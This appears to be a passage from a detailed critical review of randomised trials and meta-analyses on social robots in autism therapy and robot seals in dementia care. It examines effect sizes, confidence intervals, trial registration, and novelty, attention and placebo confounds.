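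Two of the 25 children in the robot group rejected the games when they noticed that the therapist was controlling NAO.

### Two trials that favoured the robot

*Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2024) randomly assigned 60 autistic children to a programme led by a robot, one led by a person, or a control group, with 20 in each. In direct assessments, the robot group scored better on communication and social interaction than either other group (*p* < 0.01). In a simple comparison of two groups of 20, a difference has to be at least about 0.85 standard deviations to reach *p* < 0.01. That is a large effect, and a trial this small probably exaggerates it.

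For parents' reports, the abstract gives a significant change within the robot group but no comparison with the other groups. A significant change in one group does not show that it improved more than the others. If one group improves by six points and another by five, the first change may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the groups hardly differ. The abstract also does not report whether the human-led programme did better than the control group. If it did not, the trial compared the robot with a programme that had no detectable effect, and a better human-led programme might have matched the robot. Chung and colleagues suggest that future studies add a later assessment to see whether the gains last.

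An Italian team found an even sharper contrast when it tested iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Children used role play, such as ordering in a café, to practise theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction* reports a crossover trial of 32 children with an average age of 7.5, in which each child had one treatment first and then switched to the other. They improved significantly after training with the robot, but not after standard therapy. An active control, in which a clinician imitated the robot's behaviour, brought no improvement either.

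The active control strengthens the trial because it suggests that the exercises alone did not produce the gains. But the result is hard to reconcile with DREAM, in which a person and a robot running the same games achieved similar results. The trials differed in the robot, the skill and the children's ages, so both results could be right. It is still surprising that a trained clinician delivering the same role play produced no measurable gains.

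Crossover trials are also an awkward way to test teaching. They work best when a treatment's effect disappears soon after the treatment stops, as with many drugs. The Italian team left one or two weeks between treatments, but a child who has learned to see another person's point of view should not forget it in that time. Children who started with the robot would then begin standard therapy with a higher score and less room to improve, which could make standard therapy look worse than it is.

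The same team later tried a much cheaper toy robot. In the pilot study *Sally and… Cozmo?* (Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues, 2025), 14 children had both standard therapy and training with the toy, which a therapist controlled. Their theory of mind and emotion recognition improved more with the toy. The study adds only a little to the evidence from the iCub trial, because it used the same crossover design with even fewer children.

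### The Kaspar trial's plan

*Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial* (Mengoni, Irvine and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller trial planned in Britain to find out whether a large one would be practical. The researchers planned to recruit 40 children aged five to ten from a National Health Service trust. Half would play games with a therapist and the robot Kaspar, and half would play the same games with the therapist alone. Each child would have two sessions to get used to the set-up, then six weekly treatment sessions.

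This plan avoids the main weakness of the Dutch trial because the therapist takes part in both treatments. The research assistant collecting the data would not know each child's group. However, the likely main outcomes for a full trial were questionnaires for parents, who would know the group and could watch the sessions through a one-way mirror.

Mengoni and colleagues published in advance their conditions for going on to a full trial. They had to recruit more than 40 per cent of the families they approached and lose fewer than 35 per cent of those who joined, and families had to complete at least 80 per cent of the questionnaires. These are sensible conditions for a feasibility study. But the team also required the 80 per cent confidence interval for the effect on a likely main outcome to exclude zero, unless there was strong evidence for changing the design.

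With 20 children in each group, that interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so the observed effect must exceed about 0.4. If Kaspar had a true effect of 0.35, the trial would meet this condition only about four times in ten. If Kaspar had no effect, the trial would meet it in Kaspar's favour about one time in ten. A rule like this can easily stop research on a robot that helps modestly, although finding modest benefits is the main reason for running a full trial.

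### Which teams registered their trials in time?

Registering a trial before it starts creates a public, dated record of its main outcome, so the team can't choose one after seeing the results. The Dutch trial shows how much the choice of outcome can matter.

The Dutch team registered its trial on 1 August 2014 and recruited children from June 2015 to December 2016. Registering before recruitment is good practice, but it still left room for interpretation because each main outcome had more than one time point, and parents and teachers both filled in the SRS. The researchers corrected for multiple testing within each type of rater and time point, but not across all of them.

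DREAM's clinic trial started on 1 March 2017, and its registration first appeared on 5 September that year. Billing and colleagues call the trial "pre-registered", which is true only of the children who joined after the registration appeared. The registration is useful evidence of what the team intended, because it appeared more than a year before the trial ended. It is therefore more important to know why the ADOS went from a minor outcome in the registration to the measure of the treatment's effect in 2020.

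Chung and colleagues registered their trial on 10 May 2021, almost three years before publication, but they do not state in the abstract when they recruited the children.

The iCub team registered its trial after the data were complete. ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* (2025), an entry in a public trial registry, shows that the first child joined in January 2019 and the last in December 2023. The registration is dated 6 May 2025, almost 17 months after the last child joined. The team's dataset dates from October 2024. The entry lists a single outcome, a standard test of theory of mind, and the hypothesis that the robot would bring improvements "not observed in human-led interventions". The team did find this, but it registered the hypothesis too late for the result to count as a successful prediction.

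The entry also gives a total of 46 children, while the published trial had 32. The total may include the 14 children from the toy robot study, since according to the entry the ethical approval covers several studies with the same design. If so, the difference doesn't mean that 14 children dropped out. If the team had registered the trial in 2018, before the first child joined, the registration could have established how many children they planned to include and which result they planned to treat as the main one.

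## What do the trials add up to when pooled?

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of several trials into a weighted average. If the true effect is the same in every trial, pooling ten trials of 24 children each gives about as precise an estimate as one trial of 240, so pooling seems like a good way to make up for small samples. Since 2022, at least five teams have pooled trials of robot-assisted therapy for autistic children. Their average effects range from about a third of a standard deviation to more than four fifths.

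*The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) pooled only randomised trials, under a plan registered in advance. Seven trials of social functioning gave an average *g* of 0.35. Only two trials were pooled for emotional skills, with an average of 0.63 (interval −1.43 to 2.69), and only three for motor skills, with an average of −0.10 (interval −1.08 to 0.89).

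Two analyses from 2025 at first look more favorable to robots. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.83 across all kinds of outcome, according to the abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Zhou and colleagues found 0.66, according to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Evaluating the effectiveness of intelligent interaction technology in autism interventions*, but they pooled robots with virtual and augmented reality. They drew no conclusion about robots alone because those results varied too much. The most recent analysis is *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, by Gaeun Kim and Jinmi Jeon.

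| Analysis | What it pooled | Children | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouroupa and colleagues, 2022 | 7 randomised trials, social outcomes | about 200 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 studies, all outcomes | 408 | 0.83 | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | 13 studies of robots and virtual or augmented reality | 459 | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.05 |
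| Kim and Jeon, 2026 | 5 randomised trials, social and communication outcomes | 151 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 |

The results in the first and last rows are closer than they look, since their averages are similar and the 2022 interval lies entirely inside the 2026 one. Wang and colleagues' result is the outlier, because the bottom of its interval is above the top of the 2022 interval.

### The 2026 figures by hand

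The usual multiple of the standard error in a confidence interval is 1.96, which assumes that we know how much the true effect varies between trials. Five trials give only a rough idea of that. Kim and Jeon therefore used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which estimates the standard error from the actual scatter of the results and uses a larger multiple when there are few trials. For five trials it is 2.776. The standard error here is 0.35, so the interval is

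0.45 ± 2.776 × 0.35 = −0.52 to 1.42

The average effect across trials like these could be a moderate disadvantage, nothing, or an enormous benefit. Kim and Jeon used an older method in their original submission, then switched to this one, which is more reliable for small pools. Even with the smaller multiple of 1.96, the interval would still include zero, running from about −0.2 to 1.1.

For the prediction interval, we add the variance of the true effect between trials, which Kim and Jeon put at 0.453, to the squared standard error:

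0.45 ± 2.776 × √(0.453 + 0.35²) = −1.66 to 2.56

The effect in a new clinic could range from severe harm to an implausibly large benefit. Even if the estimated average and variance were accurate, children with the robot would do worse than the comparison group in about a quarter of settings.

Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the trials' results, so larger trials alone would not have resolved it. Even with thousands of children in each of the five trials, the standard error would still be √(0.453/5), or 0.30, and the confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.3.

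Kouroupa and colleagues found no such disagreement. Their *I*², the share of the variation in results that chance does not explain, was 0 per cent for social outcomes, compared with 75 per cent in the 2026 pool. However, seven small trials can easily give an *I*² of zero even when the true effects differ. Replacing 1.96 with 2.447, the multiple for seven trials, widens their interval to 0.03 to 0.67, which only just excludes zero. The difference between the two reviews therefore comes partly from the correction, but more from the choice of trials.

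### The same trials, sorted differently

The two pools seem to share only two trials, the Dutch one and the small Korean one. The two largest effects in the 2026 pool, both 1.07, come from a Hong Kong trial that taught gestures and a Japanese study of joint attention. Kouroupa and colleagues counted the gesture trial as a test of motor skills, which is defensible because a gesture is both a movement and a way of communicating. They left what appears to be the same Japanese study out of their meta-analysis because they classed it as non-randomised. If it is the same study, one of the reviews must be wrong about whether it was randomised.

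A third trial in the 2026 pool had an effect of 0.52. If the five trials had roughly equal weight, the published average and standard error are possible only if one of the other two trials had an effect of about 0.4 and the other about −0.8, which would be a large advantage for the comparison group. But Kim and Jeon say the two groups improved about equally in both trials. By the same rough arithmetic, the four trials left after dropping the one at −0.8 would average about 0.8, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.3. Kim and Jeon tested the effect of leaving out single trials only for results that were already statistically significant, so they didn't check this one. If one small trial can turn a large, significant benefit into an uncertain one, we shouldn't put much faith in either result.

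Reviewers also have to pick one result from each trial, and the Dutch trial offered several. Kim and Jeon list the SRS as their measure for this trial, but the result they describe, 0.52, is for how often children started an exchange themselves. After the fact, a reviewer could easily justify using the 0.88 from parents' SRS ratings at follow-up, which would raise the pooled average to about 0.52, or counting the parents' non-significant SRS result at the end of treatment as zero, which would lower it to about 0.35.

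The pooled social effect of 0.35 largely measures how children behave while a robot is in the room. Judging by the trials that Kouroupa and colleagues excluded, their social pool includes two trials in which each child had a single session with the robot, lasting six minutes with the dinosaur Pleo in one and 15 minutes with the elephant-like Probo in the other. These two probably supply about half of the pool's weight. In most of the studies in the review, researchers scored videos of the sessions, and in 95 per cent they knew which treatment they were watching, usually because the robot was visible.

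The review's total of 346 participants seems to count the 24 children in the Pleo trial twice, once for the robot and once for the adult, although each child met both. This overstates the number of children but doesn't exaggerate the effect.

### Studies without a control group

Suppose autistic children gain 0.5 standard deviations over a few months through development and ordinary schooling, and robot sessions add another 0.35. A controlled trial would find an effect of 0.35. A study that only compares children before and after the sessions would find 0.85, and a meta-analysis that mixes the two designs would give an estimate between the two.

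This may largely explain the high average that Wang and colleagues found. They report that effects varied with the experimental design and with whether a study had a control group, so some studies evidently had none. The abstract gives no separate average for the controlled studies, which a clinic would need.

Controlled trials also differ in what the control group gets. de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, analysed 78 controlled studies of robots that taught things like vocabulary and mathematics. The robots had an average effect of 0.75 compared with no training and 0.31 compared with a human teacher. When the robot assisted a teacher the effect was 0.88, and when it replaced the teacher it was −0.06. The analysis excluded studies of autistic people, so these numbers don't carry over to autism therapy, but they show why pooling different comparisons can mislead. In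 three of the 12 trials that Kouroupa and colleagues pooled across all outcomes, the control group was on a waiting list. In most of the rest, a person did similar activities with the children. A school can't learn from an average of those two comparisons whether a robot is better than nothing or better than the teacher it already employs.

### Children who appear in several papers

Research teams often publish several papers about the same children. If a meta-analysis counts four papers on one group as four trials, it treats the evidence as four times larger than it is and halves the standard error. Kim and Jeon found four groups of participants who appeared in more than one paper, including the 415 people in the Australian PARO trial, who appeared in four papers. The 34 papers in their review therefore describe at most 27 separate groups.

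They let each group contribute only once to each average. This is a good rule, but it still requires choosing which paper to keep. For the Dutch trial, they kept the paper on children starting exchanges. They set aside the paper with the trial's main outcomes, calling it a secondary analysis.

A similar problem arises within a single paper that reports many measures. A child who does well on one measure will tend to do well on the others, so measures of the same child are not independent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call their 58 effect sizes, taken from 14 studies, independent. Their narrow confidence interval suggests that this overlap affected the result. With 408 children in two equal groups, the standard error cannot be smaller than 2/√408, or 0.10, so the interval should extend at least 0.19 on either side of the average. Theirs extends only 0.17, even though they found significant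 variation between effects, which should widen it. The analysis must have counted some children more than once, relied on before-and-after comparisons, or both.

Allowing for the overlap would not bring the average near zero. If a child's scores on different measures have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to roughly 0.55 to 1.10. The missing control groups are a more serious problem because they can shift the average itself.

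A 2025 analysis of 20 trials with 532 children, in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*, used a three-level model, which deals with overlapping measures by estimating separately how much effects vary within studies and between them. Its results were also more favourable to robots than those of the 2026 review.

### Testing for missing trials

Reviewers look for signs of selective publication with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely and evenly around the average, while large ones should sit close to it. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. Egger's test is a statistical test for this asymmetry.

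Kouroupa and colleagues saw no obvious asymmetry in a funnel plot, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant bias when they ran Egger's test on trials of a mix of technologies. Neither result is very reassuring, because the test has little power with so few studies. Reviewers usually want at least ten, and Kim and Jeon did not run it because none of their pools had that many. Funnel plots are also hard to read when nearly every trial is small, since there is no large trial to show where the tip of the funnel should be. A lopsided plot can also have causes other than publication bias, such as small trials delivering the therapy more carefully.

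Kouroupa and colleagues also made a more direct check for unpublished work by searching theses and other literature outside journals. They left five randomised trials out of their averages, some because the papers lacked the necessary figures and their authors did not supply them. Four of the five had reported a benefit from the robot, so leaving them out probably didn't inflate the average. Nobody can check this for trials that were never reported anywhere.

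### What "very low" certainty means

Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of each pooled result with GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use. Randomised trials start at "high", and reviewers can lower this to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for any of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency between trials, indirectness (evidence about somewhat different people or treatments from those in question), imprecision and selective publication. "Very low" means that the true effect may well be quite different from the estimate. Evidence for a therapy that works can get this rating if the trials are poor enough.

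Kim and Jeon lowered the rating of the autism result by one level for each of three reasons: bias, because the children and therapists knew who had the robot; a wide confidence interval; and indirectness, because every trial studied autistic children with humanoid robots. The third reason makes little sense, since the result is about autistic children and humanoid robots. Inconsistency would have been a better reason, but they rated it "not serious" despite an *I*² of 75 per cent. They did mark down their agitation result for inconsistency, with an *I*² of only 29 per cent. Replacing indirectness with inconsistency would leave the autism result's rating at "very low".

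They judged the risk of selective reporting to be low in all 34 papers, which was probably too generous. They also mention that several papers analysed secondary outcomes instead of the main outcome registered in advance, which is a warning sign of selective reporting.

The rating doesn't account for the DREAM trials. Kim and Jeon searched for studies up to 29 April 2026, four months after those trials came out, but the newest trial they included dates from 2024. The two DREAM trials had 132 children, almost as many as the whole pool of 151. If both had found a difference of exactly zero and all seven trials had equal weight, the average would fall from 0.45 to about 0.3, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9. Including DREAM would then make a very large average benefit less likely, but it would still be unclear whether there is a small one.

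### Robots for other groups

Autistic children are one of several groups in Kim and Jeon's review, which covers 2,476 people. Many of the others were older people with dementia, often in trials of the robot seal PARO. The table gives the other six results, with positive numbers favouring the robot.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
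| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

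Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions in dementia, is statistically significant, and leaving out any one of five of the six trials makes it non-significant. In the results table for one of those five, anxiety and depression scores appear to rise more with the robot, although the paper concludes that stress and anxiety fell. Kim and Jeon took the numbers to be the size of the decrease. Without that trial, the average is 0.40, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.91.

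The average for stress and pain is the largest in the table but the hardest to use, because it combines children having a drip inserted, healthy children under social stress, autistic children and older adults. A robot that is good at distracting a child from a needle for five minutes may still be no use to an anxious person in a care home.

### What the averages leave open

For autistic children, the 2026 confidence interval excludes only an average harm of more than half a standard deviation and an average benefit of more than 1.4 standard deviations. If we accept the 2022 analysis's choice of trials, its interval makes an average harm to social behaviour unlikely and an average benefit of 0.8 standard deviations or more very unlikely. But it can't rule out a zero effect on everyday social life, because so much of the pooled data measures behaviour during sessions. None of these averages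 rules out a large benefit for some children.

The pooled analyses so far don't clearly show which children benefit, or where. Kouroupa and colleagues report larger effects in clinics (0.57) than in schools (−0.16) and describe the difference as significant. However, their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.41 for the gap of 0.73, which leaves it just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). They also found larger effects in younger children and report a *p*-value of 0.02, but their test statistic of −1.97 corresponds to 0.049 in the usual two-sided test. Zhou and colleagues also found larger effects in preschool children, though not for robots specifically. Effects rose with longer sessions in Wang and colleagues' analysis, but Kouroupa and colleagues found no significant link with total session time.

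More trials of the same kind would only make the estimate of the average effect more precise. If effects vary as much as the 2026 review estimates, it would take about 60 trials of the present size to estimate the average to within 0.2, and the prediction interval for a single clinic would still run from about −0.9 to 1.8. Narrowing that interval requires knowing why the trials' results differ, and the pooled trials can't separate the possible causes because each team used its own robot, exercises and outcome measure. A large trial that used the same robot, lessons and measures in many clinics could at least show how much the effect varies from place to place.

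## How much of the effect is novelty, extra attention or expectation?

Even when children in a robot group improve more than other children, the robot may not be the cause. Those children also met something new, often spent extra time with a helpful adult, and had parents who hoped the robot would work. Any of these could raise their scores, and they require different tests. A long study gives novelty time to fade but doesn't remove the effect of parents' hopes. A good comparison group can control for extra attention in a study of any length.

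### How long does novelty last?

The novelty effect fades through habituation, as people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* points out that many participants in robot studies have hardly any experience with robots and often react more positively because of this. Researchers who measure only first reactions therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot will do in everyday use.

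*The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week trial of a humanoid robot in an elementary school. The children were extremely excited at first, but played with the robot less and less often. Even so, by the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class and made an information board about its character. In another study, researchers put a robot called QRIO in a toddlers' playroom for several hours at a time. Its dance routines were meant to hold the children's interest, but after about two months it was no longer the centre of attention.

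A benefit can also persist as interest in the robot fades. Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, summarise a study in which autistic children gradually paid less attention to a NAO robot while their joint attention improved.

Nobody has established how long the novelty lasts. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, a five-week study of people caring for relatives or friends, says the field has no clear definition of this "honeymoon period". After ten sessions, the researchers still could not tell whether it was over. The nine early autism trials that Robinson and colleagues reviewed had a median of four sessions, so most probably ended while the robot was still new.

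Researchers can test for novelty by measuring the children every week. A benefit that comes from novelty should be largest at the start and shrink as the children get used to the robot, while one that comes from learning should grow. Researchers can also change the robot's games or voice once interest has fallen. If scores suddenly recover, the children were probably responding to newness.

### A month with a robot at home

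*Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few autism studies long enough to look for this pattern. Twelve families kept a robot at home for a month. The children were aged 6 to 12, and all had a nonverbal IQ of at least 70. The robot was an early version of Jibo, a 12-inch tabletop device with animated eyes and a head that turns. It worked without an operator.

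The child and a caregiver, usually the mother, played games with the robot on a touchscreen for half an hour a day. In one game, the child built a rocket while the caregiver looked away, then had to tell the caregiver how to build the same one. The robot looked from the child to the screen and then to the caregiver, to encourage the child to look at the caregiver too.

The children seemed to stay interested. Sessions averaged 27 minutes at the start of the month and 25 at the end. This is weak evidence, because the families had agreed to daily sessions and the robot stopped after 30 minutes. Each day, caregivers also rated how easy it was to engage the child, and the ratings showed no trend.

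Ramnauth later analysed 156 hours of video of 13 children from this study. Software estimated where each child and caregiver was looking. In a check against human coders, it identified the right target for 88 per cent of the children's looks and 94 per cent of the caregivers'.

The video shows habituation that did not appear in the caregivers' ratings. The children's looks at the robot shortened from an average of 14.5 seconds in the second week to 10 seconds in the third, and kept getting shorter to the end. Meanwhile, they turned towards their caregivers more often in the last week than in the first. After the second week, they were also more likely to look at the caregiver after making eye contact with the robot, as the designers had intended. Ramnauth concludes that the improvements became clearer after two weeks and recommends that similar studies last longer than that.

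This counts against a pure novelty effect, which should have been strongest in the first week. But a child who is getting bored with a robot has more attention for the other person at the table, so boredom could have produced some of the extra looks. The study also had no comparison group, and a month of daily board games might have had a similar result.

The changes in gaze are also hard to interpret as benefits. The average look at a caregiver became about 3.3 seconds shorter over the first three weeks and recovered by only 1.9 seconds in the fourth, leaving it shorter than at the start. Ramnauth treats the late recovery as an improvement. But eye contact between child and caregiver also became shorter over the month, and Ramnauth counts that as an improvement too, because the children needed less of it before the pair attended to something together. If longer and shorter looks can both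 count as progress, the analysis is stronger evidence that behaviour changed than that it improved.

### What remained after the robot left

Scassellati and colleagues also tested joint attention without the robot. A researcher played with the child and used six natural prompts during play, such as greeting the child or looking at something to see whether the child would look too. Nine children had usable scores at all four time points.

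| Time of test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.2 |

The children gained 5.2 points during the month with the robot (*p* = 0.001), having gained nothing in the month before. Thirty days after the robot left, they scored 2.6 points higher than on the first day. This was about half of the original gain and was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.083). The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 5.5 points, so the children may have kept all of the improvement or lost all of it.

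Disability Scoop's *'Social Robots' Show Promise As Autism Intervention* (2018) quotes Scassellati as saying that the children showed "improvements that persisted even when the robots were not around". That is true of the test on the last day, when the robot was set aside after a month of use. But a reader could easily think the gains lasted after the robot had left the home, which the study could not establish.

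Scores moved partway back to their old level after the robot left, and Scassellati and colleagues take this as a sign that their programme caused the gain. This is reasonable, but the programme also gave each child more than ten hours of play with a caregiver. If the play was what helped, and families did less of it once the robot had gone, scores would have changed in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the robot's own contribution, and they call the study an open-label pilot, meaning everyone knew who was getting the treatment.

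### Choosing a comparison group

Extra attention is easier to test than novelty or expectation, because an active control group gets the same amount of attention. Each common comparison rules out some of these explanations but not others.

| Robot group compared with | What could explain a benefit, apart from the robot |
|---|---|
| The same children before the robot arrived | Development, practice at the test, attention, novelty, expectation |
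| Children on a waiting list | Attention, the exercises, novelty, expectation |
| Children doing the same exercises with a person | Novelty, higher hopes for the robot, differences between therapists |
| People given the same robot switched off | The novelty of its movements and sounds, higher hopes for a working robot |
| Children given another new device or an animal | Differences in how new each one is and how much people expect of it |

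The trial of the robot seal PARO in dementia combined two of these ideas. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes with 415 residents to three conditions. Residents in nine homes had PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the other nine homes continued with usual care.

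In both seal groups, an assistant handed over the seal with a short script, left the resident alone with it, and came back 15 minutes later, so the two groups had the same visits and the same soft object to hold. Each research assistant worked with only one of the three groups, and the team kept the assistants unaware of the other two. This precaution is useful when researchers can't hide the treatment, because an assistant who knows only about the switched-off seal has no reason to expect it to have little effect.

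The researchers filmed the residents before and during sessions and coded their behaviour. Compared with usual care, PARO brought slightly more pleasure (*d* = 0.20) and slightly less agitation (*d* = 0.12). PARO did not differ significantly from the switched-off seal on either measure, but without that comparison a care home could have concluded that the robot worked. Residents did look at the working robot more (*d* = 0.61) and talk to it more (*d* = 0.29) than the switched-off one, so its movements and sounds increased engagement.

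Compared with usual care, the switched-off seal produced about 60 per cent of PARO's reduction in agitation and 30 per cent of its increase in pleasure. It reduced the time residents showed no emotion slightly more than PARO did. These shares are very uncertain. For agitation, the confidence interval for the difference between the two seals includes both zero and a difference larger than PARO's whole advantage over usual care. The trial therefore gives a care home little evidence for paying extra for the robotics to improve mood or reduce agitation, though it does not rule out some added benefit to mood.

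Most of these measurements describe what happened while the resident had the seal. When care staff rated residents' agitation over the previous two weeks, the three groups did not differ. The working robot may also have had a drawback. In the fifth week, residents showed more anger with it than with the switched-off seal, though this difference was no longer significant by the tenth week.

PARO held people's gaze almost as well at the end of the ten weeks as at the start. Novelty could still explain this, because most of the residents had severe cognitive impairment. Someone who does not remember Monday's visit may find the seal new again on Wednesday. A child with a good memory would probably get used to it sooner.

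Later studies have not always used such careful comparisons. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one session a week with three, and left out an untreated group because many studies had already supported PARO. If residents with three sessions did better, either the robot or the additional company could be responsible. Equal improvement in both groups would not show that the robot or the extra sessions had helped. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* included trials with comparison groups ranging from waiting lists to switched-off robots, so its averages for dementia cannot separate the effect of the robotics from that of a visit and a soft toy.

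### A robot dog as the control

Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) tested whether therapy dogs help children in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*. They used a robot, which is usually the treatment being tested, to control for attention and novelty. The 65 participants were aged 7 to 16, and about half had autism and half had Down syndrome. Twenty-four had five weekly sessions with a therapist and a live dog, 21 had the same sessions with a toy robot dog called CHiP, and 20 had no treatment. In the sessions, the children practised giving commands, recognising emotions and leading the dog through an obstacle course they had built.

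Parents rated their children's social skills on a five-point scale before and after. On questions about understanding social situations, the average rose by 0.30 points in the robot group and by 0.27 points in the untreated group, which had only waited. A study of the robot group alone could have reported its gain as a success. The robot group did not improve significantly more than the untreated group on any of the six scales.

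The live dog did somewhat better than the robot. Parents' ratings of emotion regulation, which cover behavior such as sudden outbursts of anger, rose by 0.35 points with the dog, 0.11 with the robot and 0.07 without treatment. In a separate analysis of individual change, the dog group improved significantly more than both others on this scale, but it had started lowest and so had the most room to improve.

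Van Der Steen and colleagues write that emotional attunement, such as comforting someone who is sad, improved more in the dog group than in the robot or no-treatment group. But their main model compared each therapy only with no treatment. The gap between dog and robot in that model is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The trial was also less well controlled than its title suggests. The researchers randomly assigned children to the dog or to no treatment, but recruited the robot group separately and later. One researcher delivered all the robot sessions at a university, while several certified therapists worked with the dogs. Differences between therapists, places or stages of the pandemic could therefore have affected the comparison.

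Van Der Steen and colleagues note that the robot dog may have been newer and more interesting to the children than a real one. Newness can also put children off. In an earlier study they cite, children aged three to six approached the robot dog AIBO more often than a live dog, but 30.5 per cent refused contact with the robot, compared with 18.2 per cent who refused contact with the live dog.

Van Der Steen and colleagues suggest that a robot dog could be a promising alternative for children who are allergic to dogs or afraid of them, because most scales showed no significant difference between the groups. This argument is weak because the robot had no detectable advantage over doing nothing. A better robot or a longer course of therapy might still help, but a clinic would need evidence of that before offering the robot as a substitute.

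### How much can hope change the scores?

In a drug trial, researchers can give the comparison group a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the drug. Parents and clinicians don't know who is getting the drug, so their hopes should be about equal for both groups. Improvement in the placebo group then shows how much scores can rise without an active treatment.

*Placebo response in pharmacological and dietary supplement trials of autism spectrum disorder* pooled 86 trials in which 2,360 people, mostly children and adolescents, took a placebo. Their social and communication difficulties fell by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.39), and their repetitive behaviour fell by 0.23. About 19 per cent of participants were rated at least "much improved".

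Parents' ratings may be especially sensitive to expectation. In *Exit interviews from two randomised placebo-controlled phase 3 studies with caregivers*, all but one of the caregivers of children on placebo reported at least a minimal improvement, and some reported a major one. Robot studies often use the same instruments as drug trials. *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* reports a substantial placebo response on the SRS, the main outcome in a trial of balovaptan, an experimental autism drug.

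Not all of this improvement comes from expectation. *Mediators of Placebo Response to Cannabinoid Treatment in Children* distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect. The placebo response is all the improvement that follows an inactive treatment, and the placebo effect is the part that comes from things like expectation and a good relationship with the doctor. The response also includes regression to the mean. Families often seek help when problems are at their worst, so the next measurement is likely to be closer to normal even if nothing is done.

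A comparison group cancels out any improvement that both groups share, so novelty, attention and expectation bias a robot trial only to the extent that they raise scores more in one group than in the other. Suppose hope raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations among families who get a robot and by 0.1 among families on a waiting list. A useless robot would then appear to have an effect of 0.2, more than half of the average social effect of 0.35 that Kouroupa and colleagues found. However, most of the trials they reviewed had active comparison groups, whose parents may have been more hopeful than parents on a waiting list, so the bias may have been smaller.

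Such a bias could easily have affected the caregivers' ratings in the home study. Straight after playing with the robot, they used its screen to rate the child's eye contact and communication. On the first day, all 12 rated the child's eye contact with them 3 out of 5, and on the last day the average was 3.75. The identical starting scores suggest that they took 3 to mean "the same as usual" and were rating how much the child had changed. Scassellati and colleagues think it unlikely that closer attention to the child's behaviour explains the whole increase, because these parents already watched for such changes. But even parents who know their child well can give higher ratings because they hope for improvement.

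Parents who expect a treatment to work may see improvement where there is none. Blinded raters can correct for this bias, and a gap between parents' and teachers' ratings, as in the Dutch trial, is a reason to look for it. But expectations can also change how parents behave. A mother who believes a treatment is working may talk to her child more, and the child may respond. Researchers call both effects placebo by proxy, because the expectations are the parent's, not the patient's. When a parent's behaviour has helped the child, a blinded clinician will see a real improvement that the robot's lessons did not cause.

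Researchers can give both groups a robot, since they cannot hide it from families. The robot could teach joint attention in one group and, for the same amount of time, tell stories and play songs in the other. The researchers would truthfully tell parents that they were comparing two robot programmes, and would ask parents before the first session how much improvement they expected. If expectations were similar in both groups, a difference in blinded ratings would be good evidence that the lessons helped. A third group, taught the same lessons by a person or a tablet, would be needed to test whether the robot was necessary.

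### Can novelty be useful?

Some researchers would rather use the novelty effect than wait for it to pass, and *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* recommends "embracing" it when it suits a study's purpose. In autism therapy, the argument is that a child who will not sit down with a therapist may do so to see a robot, and that if the child learns to take turns during the first weeks, it does not matter that the robot later becomes boring.

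For this to work, the robot has to get children to practise more or better than they otherwise would, and the practice has to produce learning that lasts after the robot is gone. In DREAM's clinic trial, greater engagement did not bring more learning. This is evidence against the argument in the case of children who will accept ordinary therapy, but it is much weaker evidence about children who refuse it, who would have the most to gain from a robot's appeal. A good test would be to recruit those children and offer some of them another new toy instead of the robot, since a $20 puppet might attract them just as well.

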